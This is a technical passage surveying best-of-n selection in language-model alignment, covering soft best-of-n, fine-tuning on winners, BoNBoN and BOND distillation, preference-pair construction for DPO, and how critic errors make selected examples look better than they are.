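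The two methods can still produce similar distributions. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, a temperature at which a tilt of the raw score approximates best-of-n. This temperature is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores and falls slowly as n grows, roughly as 1/√(2 log n). For normally distributed scores, equating the two methods' KL divergences from the base model gives a temperature of 0.52 standard deviations at n = 16 and 0.33 at n = 256. Because the standard deviation differs between prompts, best-of-n behaves like softmax weighting with a separate temperature for each prompt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of text, best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum become equivalent as sequences get longer, if n grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment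 with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to sequences in which each symbol can depend on earlier ones. For a long answer, such an n is far beyond any practical budget, so these theorems are more useful for explaining the resemblance than for predicting results at n = 16.

### Soft best-of-n

A developer can also draw n candidates and sample one with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces this rule. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero, and as β grows the choice approaches uniform, which recovers the base policy. If β stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the softmax tilt π*.

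This is also the distribution that softmax-weighted fine-tuning aims at when each prompt has n candidates and the weights sum to one within the prompt. Training on one candidate drawn by softmax gives the same average gradient as training on all n with softmax weights, although the weighted version is less noisy. Finite-n weighting therefore falls somewhat short of π*. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of soft best-of-n from π* is at most ε if

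β ≥ 1 / log(1 + 4nε).

With ε = 0.1 nats, this allows temperatures down to 0.50 at n = 16 and 0.22 at n = 256. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, it shows why a low temperature is of little use with few candidates: the sample probably doesn't contain the outputs to which π* gives high probability.

Soft best-of-n also gives finer control than n alone. In a three-output example from the same paper, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, ordinary best-of-n stayed well below the best average reward attainable at the same divergence until n reached about 50. The soft version came close to it at every n when the temperature was high enough. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that smoothing reduces overoptimization of an inaccurate reward model, especially a poor one. Their results concern selection at answer time, but the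 reason also applies to training data, since a softmax gives an overrated candidate only part of the weight when its rivals score nearly as high.

### A winner per prompt or a shared cutoff

Keeping the highest-scoring examples across all prompts produces a different distribution from keeping the best completion for each prompt. With many prompts, it amounts to applying a single score cutoff. Completions above the cutoff keep their relative probabilities under the base policy, and those below it get probability zero. If a share w of a prompt's completions pass, each of those becomes 1/w times as likely, the KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/w), and the win rate against the base policy is 1 − w/2.

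Beirami and colleagues derive these figures for a system that redraws completions until one passes. When w is 16%, the divergence matches that of best-of-16, at 1.84 nats, but the win rate is 92%, compared with 94%. The win rate is lower because the cutoff treats all passing completions equally, whereas best-of-n still favours the better ones. Redrawing takes less computation, averaging 6.3 attempts compared with 16, but best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for a given divergence from the base policy.

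That comparison holds w fixed, but w can vary between prompts when they all share a cutoff. If half of one prompt's completions pass and only 1% of another's do, the easy prompt supplies 50 times as many examples. Its target is 0.7 nats from the base policy, while the hard prompt's is 4.6 nats away. Best-of-n selects one example per prompt, and for long answers the divergence from the base policy is nearly the same for every prompt.

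### Fine-tuning on the winners

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is the basic version of the method. It samples answers from the model, scores them with a reward model, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and repeats until the reward stops rising. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) developed it largely for practical reasons. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models at the time, typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a value function. RAFT generates, scores and trains in separate stages, so it needs only one model in memory at a time, and developers can inspect the selected answers before training on them.

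Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) follows the same pattern. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it has one stage that adds the model's own samples to the dataset and another that improves the policy on the enlarged dataset. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for maths and coding problems by using a pass-or-fail reward, and justifies the method with Dayan and Hinton's expectation-maximisation argument. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) adapts ReST to models that can answer a question themselves or search for information. It first identifies sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then selects the best sample that follows one of them, so that a lucky guess doesn't become a training example just because its answer was right.

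Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report describes one of the best-known uses of this method. Its developers sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained the smaller models on its best answers. They used this method alone in the early rounds of preference training, then added PPO. Up to the third round, they chose answers only from the previous round's model. The model kept improving overall but lost some abilities, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. They then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and report that this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

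They also plotted the highest and the median reward among up to 100 samples per prompt. As the number of samples grew, the median stayed flat while the maximum kept rising, and they interpreted the gap as the potential gain from training on the highest-scoring sample. The gap estimates the gain only in the reward model's score, and only for a model that imitates the highest-scoring samples well. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, changed during training. For a model that had already had preference training, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. Developers who reuse the initial setting may therefore get candidates that are too similar for selection to help much.

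Plain fine-tuning has done less well in controlled comparisons. Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the base policy when they fine-tuned on best-of-8 winners. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The method should work with enough winners, but it is inefficient because it generates n completions and trains on only one. Llama 2's developers repeated the process over several rounds with a much larger model, so their success doesn't contradict these results.

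### Matching the whole distribution

Several methods use the known form of the best-of-n distribution π_n to get more training signal from the same candidates. They are a form of distillation that trains a model to achieve with one sample what best-of-n sampling achieves with n.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and worst of the n completions. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-probability ratio between two completions differs from the base policy's ratio by (n − 1) times the difference in their log F. For the best and worst of n, this averages

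c_n = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 nats at n = 8. The loss therefore combines two terms,

−α log π_θ(y_best) + (1 − α) [log(π_θ(y_best)/π_θ(y_worst)) − log(π0(y_best)/π0(y_worst)) − c_n]².

The squared term sets how far apart the best and worst completions should be, with no temperature to tune. On its own, it would let the model lower the probability of both completions as long as that of the worst fell further, and in practice this shifted probability towards very long answers. The likelihood term prevents this by keeping up the probability of the best completion.

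BoNBoN was tested on a 2.8-billion-parameter model at n = 8, on dialogue and summarisation. It achieved high win rates with little change in answer length, while DPO and a related pairwise loss, IPO, nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates. In dialogue, BoNBoN's win rate was around 85%, close to the 89% that exact best-of-8 would reach. The reward model that ranked the training completions also judged the results, so the experiment measures how closely BoNBoN imitates best-of-n selection but not whether people would prefer its answers.

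BOND, from Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences in both directions:

(1 − a) KL(π_n ‖ π) + a KL(π ‖ π_n).

KL(π_n ‖ π) is large when the model rarely produces the best-of-n samples, and reducing it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on those samples. KL(π ‖ π_n) is large when the model produces outputs that selection would reject. Reducing it takes a policy-gradient step on the model's own samples, with log F as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Sessa and colleagues estimate F by comparing each sample with others from the base policy. On a news summarisation task with n = 8, fine-tuning alone (a = 0) raised the reward rank of the model's outputs less than the policy-gradient part alone. Weighting the two parts equally raised it about as much as the policy-gradient part alone and reduced both divergences.

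Variational best-of-n uses only KL(π ‖ π_n). Amini and colleagues show that a lower bound on their objective is (n − 1) times the average log F, minus the KL divergence from the base policy. Because n is just a number in this loss, a developer can raise it without drawing more completions. They estimate F once, before training, and 32 samples per prompt were enough for competitive results. They used several methods and settings to train a small model to write positive film reviews. Of the models on the frontier of win rate against KL divergence, half came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from BoNBoN and PPO. BoNBoN's poor result conflicts with the results in its own paper. The film-review test used a different model and task from that paper, but Amini and colleagues also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model like the one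 in the BoNBoN experiments. There BoNBoN was competitive only at low sampling temperatures. A separate, larger reward model judged those summaries, whereas the BoNBoN experiments used one reward model for both ranking and judging, so it is still unclear how these methods compare. Exact best-of-n at answer time outperformed every trained model in both tests by Amini and colleagues.

### Repeated rounds

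If training reproduces the winners' distribution perfectly, k rounds of best-of-n with the same critic are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k from the original policy. After one round, a completion at quantile F under the base policy sits at quantile F^n under the new model, because F^n is the probability that the best of n samples scores no higher. Each further round raises the quantile to the power n again.

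Three rounds at n = 16 are equivalent to one at n = 4,096, but require only 48 draws per prompt. The KL figure relative to the original model rises from 1.8 nats after one round to 4.5 after two and 7.3 after three. A developer who compares only neighbouring versions would underestimate this total, because each model is only 1.8 nats from its predecessor and three such steps add up to 5.5. Softmax weighting compounds more slowly in its own parameter because its exponents add, so three rounds at temperature β are equivalent to one at β/3.

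Real pipelines depart from this arithmetic. A model trained on one winner per prompt imitates the best-of-n distribution imperfectly, and any error carries over into the next round's candidates. Retraining the reward model between rounds changes the ranking, so the powers no longer multiply. *Llama 2* scored each round with the best reward model available at the time, and its training data included winners from earlier rounds, which weakened the overall selection. The figure of 4,096 is best read as the pressure that three successful rounds would put on an unchanged reward model.

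Sessa and colleagues reach a large effective n by repeatedly distilling best-of-2 or best-of-4. The trained model becomes the new reference after each round, so each round multiplies the effective n while requiring only a few samples per prompt. On the summarisation task, rewards kept rising with this method but levelled off with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16. The reward gained for a given divergence was about the same. The iteration has no built-in stopping point, and they warn that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimization.

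The practical version, J-BOND, uses best-of-2 throughout. Twelve ideal rounds of best-of-2 also reach n = 4,096. Two reference samples give too noisy an estimate of F, so the algorithm gives a completion a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both samples and zero otherwise. A median completion scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals its log F. The reference model is a moving average of the weights in training. This gave the same reward at a lower divergence than replacing the reference model every 50 steps. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved more reward for its divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

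### Training a model for later selection

If a deployed system will draw n answers and pick one, its model should be trained to maximise the reward of the selected answer rather than the quality of a single answer. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) trains the model this way.

Suppose a maths problem can be solved by method A or method B, and the model gives A a 60% chance of being right. A model trained for single answers should always use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because they all fail together. If the model instead picks A or B at random, a single answer succeeds only half the time, but two draws include a correct one 75% of the time and eight draws 99.6%. If a reliable selector then picks among the answers, the model does better by spreading its attempts over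 approaches that fail on different problems.

The gradient also gives more weight to hard problems. If one answer passes with probability p, at least one of n passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which increases with p at a rate of n(1 − p)^(n−1). At n = 32, this rate is 23 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and practically zero for one it solves half the time. Chow and colleagues also derive a version that trains only on correct answers. It resembles fine-tuning on the winners with an extra weight for each problem. At n = 32, this weight is 0.85 at a pass rate of 1%, 0.13 at 10% and almost nothing at 50%.

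"Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models" reports results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on competition maths. Training for best-of-n selection with a perfect checker raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct from 60% to 67%, while standard reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On a coding benchmark, the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

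A learned selector was harder to train for. When training used the same learned selector as the test, accuracy after best-of-32 selection rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and single-answer accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. Models trained with the true reward as the selector improved much less in best-of-32 accuracy under the learned selector, even though their 32 samples included a correct answer more often. Training with the learned selector did little to raise the chance that any of the 32 was correct. A varied set of candidates helps only when the selector can identify the good ones. In the maths example, a selector that chose between A and B at random would lower the success rate to 50%, below the 60% from always using A.

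## Building preference pairs with best-of-n

Fine-tuning on the winners discards the other n − 1 candidates. Developers can instead use one of them to form a preference pair, matching the winner with a random loser (best versus random) or with the lowest scorer (best versus worst). At n = 2, both rules reduce to an ordinary comparison of two answers.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe. The developers sampled four answers per prompt, had a judge model grade most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. They dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer a certain length.

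### Direct preference optimization

Such pairs can train either a reward model or, through direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy itself. DPO starts from the softmax tilt, π* ∝ π0 · exp(r/β), and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π0(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and DPO fits that implied reward to the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. With chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss is

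−log σ(β [log(π_θ(y_c | x)/π0(y_c | x)) − log(π_θ(y_r | x)/π0(y_r | x))]).

Training starts at π_θ = π0, where the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the implied reward gap is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

As with the squared term in BoNBoN, the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so a 10-nat gap gives the same loss even if the chosen answer lost 5 nats and the rejected one lost 15. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate training because the logarithm is steepest at low probabilities.

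### The reward implied by the pairs

Pukdee and colleagues work out what reward a Bradley-Terry model learns from best-of-n pairs when data are unlimited. Their simplest case draws the rejected answer independently from the base policy instead of from the candidate set. The learned reward is then

log(P_best-of-n(y | x)/π0(y | x)) + c(x).

To see why, take a pair of answers a and b. In the data, a is chosen over b with frequency proportional to P_best-of-n(a) · π0(b), and b is chosen over a with frequency proportional to P_best-of-n(b) · π0(a). The log of the ratio of these frequencies is the difference between the formula's values at a and b, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

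For long answers, this reward is approximately (n − 1) log F(y) plus a constant, where F(y) is the answer's quantile under the base policy. It preserves the true ranking but not the size of the differences. At n = 16, the learned gap between a median answer and one at the 90th percentile is 8.8, while the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is only 1.4. If the developer instead draws the rejected answer from a separate worst-of-n selection, the reward is approximately (n − 1) log(F/(1 − F)) and the two gaps become 33 and 36, so the model learns much more about the difference between good and excellent answers.

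DPO has a matching result. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the chosen and rejected answers are independent, the policy that minimises the loss is proportional to

π0 · (P_chosen/P_rejected)^(1/β).

When β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the base policy, this optimum is the best-of-n distribution. But developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power of 10 or more. Substituting the best-of-n formula gives F an exponent of (n − 1)/β, so pairs built from the best of 5 at β = 0.1 have the best-of-41 distribution as their optimum. A short training run on finite data won't reach that optimum, but DPO can still make a model favor high-reward answers much more strongly than the selection that produced its data.

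In practice, both answers usually come from the same candidate set, and the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly. If the selector is perfect, the better answer wins every comparison, so a reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the reward gap between the answers, and there is no finite optimum. If the rejected answer is instead drawn independently, it is better than the chosen one in 1 of every n + 1 pairs, and these reversals keep the gaps finite. Reversals become rare as n grows, so the two kinds of dataset become more alike. For reward models with bounded outputs, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the difference in learned gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(n − 1) for best-versus-random pairs, and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs.

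### Wider margins, fewer useful comparisons

Larger n makes each comparison easier to learn from because the learned reward gap between the two answers, or margin, grows roughly in proportion to n. A reward model can then make larger errors without reversing the order of the answers. But larger n also concentrates the comparisons on extreme answers. The table shows the margin for an independently drawn rejected answer and the share of pairs in which both answers come from the middle half of the quality range.

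| n | Margin between the 50th and 90th percentiles | Both answers in the middle half, best versus random | Both answers in the middle half, best versus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 18% | 6% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two reward functions the model could represent, they divide how much the functions' margins differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. When it is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training data and still rank the test answers differently. Their bounds on connectivity shrink exponentially with n, apart from a residual term in the upper bound. Their bound on estimation error has n² times connectivity in the denominator, so raising n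 lowers this bound until connectivity falls faster than n² grows.

In a synthetic test, a small neural network defined the true reward, and reward models were trained on different numbers of pairs. With few pairs, larger n gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, n = 2 did at least as well as any larger n, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8.

Pukdee and colleagues then used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. Training on 2,048 pairs at n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at n = 2, but required 32,768 generated answers instead of 16,384. Smaller n caught up with larger n as the number of pairs grew but never overtook it, unlike in the synthetic test. They suggest that the UltraFeedback test pairs were less evenly spread over the possible answers, which would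 make the missing comparisons less important. Best-versus-worst pairs performed better than best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce, and about the same when data were plentiful.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are expensive and a small n when generation is the main cost. But a large n saves labelling effort only if annotators can pick out the best candidate at a glance, as they might with images. The paper estimates that finding each winner takes about log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons. Finding 2,048 winners at n = 16 would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the equally accurate dataset at n = 2.

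The margin also depends on the base policy's other answers, because log(F(a)/F(b)) grows with the share of them that fall between a and b in quality. Suppose a harmful answer is at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one at the 20th. Adding mediocre answers that move the acceptable one to the 50th percentile raises the margin per unit of n from 0.7 to 1.6, though neither answer has changed.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making answers in chosen score ranges more or less common before drawing n = 4 candidates. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On grade-school maths, adding high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, and removing some of the middle-scoring ones improved it. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was higher when scores were less concentrated in the middle and upper range. A developer who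 filters out mediocre candidates before selection may therefore remove answers that help the reward model distinguish bad answers from acceptable ones.

### Choosing the rejected answer

When each pair consists of the best and worst of n answers, increasing n makes both answers more extreme, and the more extreme rejected answer may hurt performance. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained Llama and Mistral models with DPO on such pairs, using between 5 and 200 samples per prompt. Performance fluctuated or declined as the number of samples rose, although one Mistral model improved slightly before declining.

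To find out why, they drew 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward-model scores. They selected the lowest and highest scorers and the answers closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven points. The table shows the results when the chosen answer is the highest scorer. Win rates are in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions with an automated judge, and are adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

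| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Rejecting an answer with a reward about two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) worked best for all four models. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answer produced the lowest training loss but worse policies, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Pairs of high-scoring answers did worst, probably because the model could hardly distinguish them.

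Their method pairs the highest-scoring of all n samples with the lowest-scoring of a random five. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for normally distributed scores it averages about μ − 1.2σ. Performance generally rose up to 200 samples. At 400 samples, the Llama instruct model won 49.1% of comparisons, compared with 42.0% for the usual best-versus-worst pairs. But the usual method had reached 48.2% with five samples in earlier work, so generating 80 times as many answers added less than a percentage point. These results are stronger evidence that extreme rejected answers are harmful than that a very large n is worthwhile.

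Pan and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the chosen answer. They sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality tiers and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. When the rejected answer was the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was the best, replacing the worst rejected answer with the second-best lowered the rate only to 33.6%. Rejecting the worst answer therefore worked best, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, but their recipe also rejects the worst of five answers, which is much less extreme than the worst of 200.

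More recent work suggests that rejected answers matter more in coding. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied which model wrote the rejected programs, all of which failed unit tests. They kept the chosen programs fixed, using solutions from a stronger model that passed the tests. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 59.7% of problems when the rejected programs came from a model its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter model. Smaller models supplied better rejected answers at every student size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Choosing failing programs to which the student assigned low probability also helped.

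Their explanation is that a near miss shares most of its features with the correct answer. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that fails only by returning zero when every number is negative is nearly right. Lowering its probability therefore also discourages much of what a correct program does. This is an argument against the standard construction, which takes both answers from the same model.

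Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, report the opposite for maths. Their method samples two solutions and, if both are wrong, has the model correct one of them using the known answer. Pairing the correction with the original mistake gave an average score of 22.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 19.8% when they used random wrong solutions instead. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone gave 11.0%, below the starting model's 17.9%. The two experiments differed in both the task and the source of the chosen answers, so it is still unclear whether near misses make good rejected answers. The fine-tuning result also limits how far Pan and colleagues' conclusion generalises. In their chat experiments, fine-tuning on the chosen answers did almost as well as a form of DPO whose rejected answers came from the current policy.

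### When a learned critic picks both sides

Pukdee and colleagues assume that the selector always identifies the truly best and worst candidates. Their UltraFeedback experiment satisfies this assumption because the same reward model selects the pairs and supplies the correct labels for the test. If a critic selects by a score r̂ that differs from the true reward r, the same theorems apply with r̂ in place of r, so the trained model recovers the critic's ranking, including its mistakes.

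A larger n can still produce more accurate labels. If true rewards and the critic's errors are independent and both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the critic orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time. With 16 candidates, it correctly orders the highest-scored candidate and a random other one about 86% of the time, and the highest-scored and lowest-scored about 99% of the time. However, the average score gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored candidates is 5.0, while the true gap is only 2.5, because selection favours answers the critic overrates at the top and underrates at the bottom. If the critic's errors are systematic, such as a preference for long answers, these figures no longer hold and the labels will mostly reflect that preference.

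In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested critic-selected pairs as training data for a new reward model. They trained a critic on half of a dataset of human preferences between summaries, then used it to pick the best and worst of 64 new summaries per prompt. They trained the new model on a mixture of human-labelled and critic-labelled pairs. In the table, accuracy is agreement with held-out human choices. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the new model's pick from 64 summaries to a single summary from the base policy.

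| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus critic-labelled random pairs (n = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best versus random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best versus worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on random pairs labelled by the critic reduced accuracy slightly because they included many close calls that the critic mislabelled. Best-versus-worst pairs improved accuracy, and the improvement grew with n up to 64. But the new model, which scores one summary at a time, only matched the accuracy of the critic, which compared two at a time and was already 72.5% accurate. The gains were smaller when the critic was less accurate.

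Pace and colleagues prove that if the critic's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, a best-versus-worst label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as n grows without limit. If ε is 0.1, that probability is at least 80%. But the condition must hold for every pair of answers, so one rare kind of answer that the critic badly overrates would violate it. Such an answer is more likely to appear among the candidates when n is large, which makes the guarantee least reliable when a developer most needs it.

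A poor enough critic can make the policy worse than the starting model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset with iterative DPO, in which a critic trained on the same dataset picks the best and worst of the model's own new answers in each round. A separate gold reward model stood in for the true reward. With clean labels, the iterative version won 84% of comparisons with the starting model and the ordinary version won 79%. With 30% of the labels reversed, the iterative version was still slightly ahead. With 45% reversed, the ordinary version won 52%, but the iterative version won only 24% after one round and 17% after three. Purely random labels would give DPO no consistent direction, so this decline suggests that the answers the critic ranked best were systematically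 worse. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that repeated rounds are especially vulnerable to label errors because each round's model becomes the reference for the next.

Checking the final answer to a maths problem removes the need for a learned critic, but it still accepts some bad solutions. Suppose the checker accepts every good solution and 5% of bad ones. If half of a model's solutions to a problem are good, about 5% of those that pass are bad. If only 2% are good, 71% of those that pass are bad. When Rao and colleagues had human experts review solutions that had passed an automatic check, the experts rejected 28% of them on problems that needed two attempts to produce a usable pair, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight. Increasing n mostly adds harder problems, because these would have produced no passing solution, and so no pair, with fewer samples.

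The effect on the trained models was less clear. Going from n = 2 to n = 16 tripled the number of training pairs but lowered a Llama model's average score from 21.7% to 20.7%. Two Qwen models improved by 1.1 and 0.2 points. When Rao and colleagues held the number of pairs at 5,000, the Llama model's score barely changed with n. In another test, they replaced 20% of the correct answers with "0". The model found a solution matching the false answer 28% of the time at n = 16, compared with 4% at n = 2. Yet after four rounds, the n = 16 model scored 19.1% and the n = 2 model 12.7%, which Rao and colleagues attribute to a shortage of valid pairs at n = 2.

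### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes the candidates, grades them, and learns from pairs of the best and worst answers. The training signal can weaken over successive rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a separate model to grade the pairs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. The Llama model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers' gradients, so its updates are small when the gradients are nearly the same.

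Their remedy takes candidates from three versions of the model. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of seven answers from the current model and seven from the initial one. They then train a temporary model on these pairs, and its best answer replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. Two rounds raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 19.7% to 29.4% and used about as much computation as four ordinary rounds. The method widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but it doesn't correct mistaken judgements because the current model still grades every answer.

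*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the model's grade for an answer is its own log-probability. With this grade, the softmax tilt at β = 1 squares every probability and then normalises. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, one ideal round raises the wrong answer's probability to 69%, and a second raises it to 84%.

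## Why selection favours overrated examples

A critic's score for a candidate is r̂ = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the critic's error. If the errors vary between candidates and average zero, a candidate picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the highest scorer has a positive expected error. This is because selection uses only the sum, so a candidate can reach the top through a high r, a high e or both.

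This proof holds for any error distribution that averages zero for each candidate. Let b be the candidate with the highest true reward, r_b. The score of b averages r_b. The winner always scores at least as high as b, so the winner's score averages at least r_b. No candidate has a true reward above r_b, so the winner's average score is at least as high as its average true reward. It is strictly higher whenever the errors can change which candidate wins.

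The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If the critic adds the same 2 points to every answer to a prompt, the ranking doesn't change. If a checker is never wrong, there is no error to select. And if a developer keeps candidates at random, as in Lambert's control experiment, the errors in their scores still average zero.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the effect in 1971, after years of disappointing returns on offshore leases. A lease is worth about the same to every bidder, so the highest bid tends to come from the company with the most optimistic estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) lists some well-known cases. In a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions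 of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, because the most optimistic estimate is further from the truth when there are more estimates. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate, but a program that keeps the top scorer doesn't make a similar correction.

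*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the effect can occur without rival bidders. A single decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper's example has three options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures below are from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the original figures after a reader found a simulation error.

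| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, because the choice then depends only on the errors. With 30 equally good options, it rises to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. One model's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, so many prompts fall near the top of this table.

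The winner's curse can affect even a single candidate if it has to pass a cutoff. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a proposed change that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error. It looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and then its score is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. A developer who keeps every answer above a fixed score therefore also collects overrated answers, even without comparing answers with each other.

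### How much of the winning score is real

Suppose each score is the sum of true reward and error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 2.50. True reward and error contribute equally to the variance in scores, so on average each accounts for 1.25 of the highest score.

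A less accurate critic gives the winning example a higher score. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores 3.95, but only 0.79 points of that reflect real quality.

| n | Score, error sd 1 | True reward | Score, error sd 2 | True reward | True reward with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
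| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 5.24 | 1.05 | 2.34 |

In general, candidates with a score of s have an average true reward of

s · σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²),

where σ_r and σ_e are the standard deviations of true reward and error. The fraction is 1/2 in the first case and 1/5 in the second. It doesn't depend on n or on how the developer selects, provided that selection uses only the scores.

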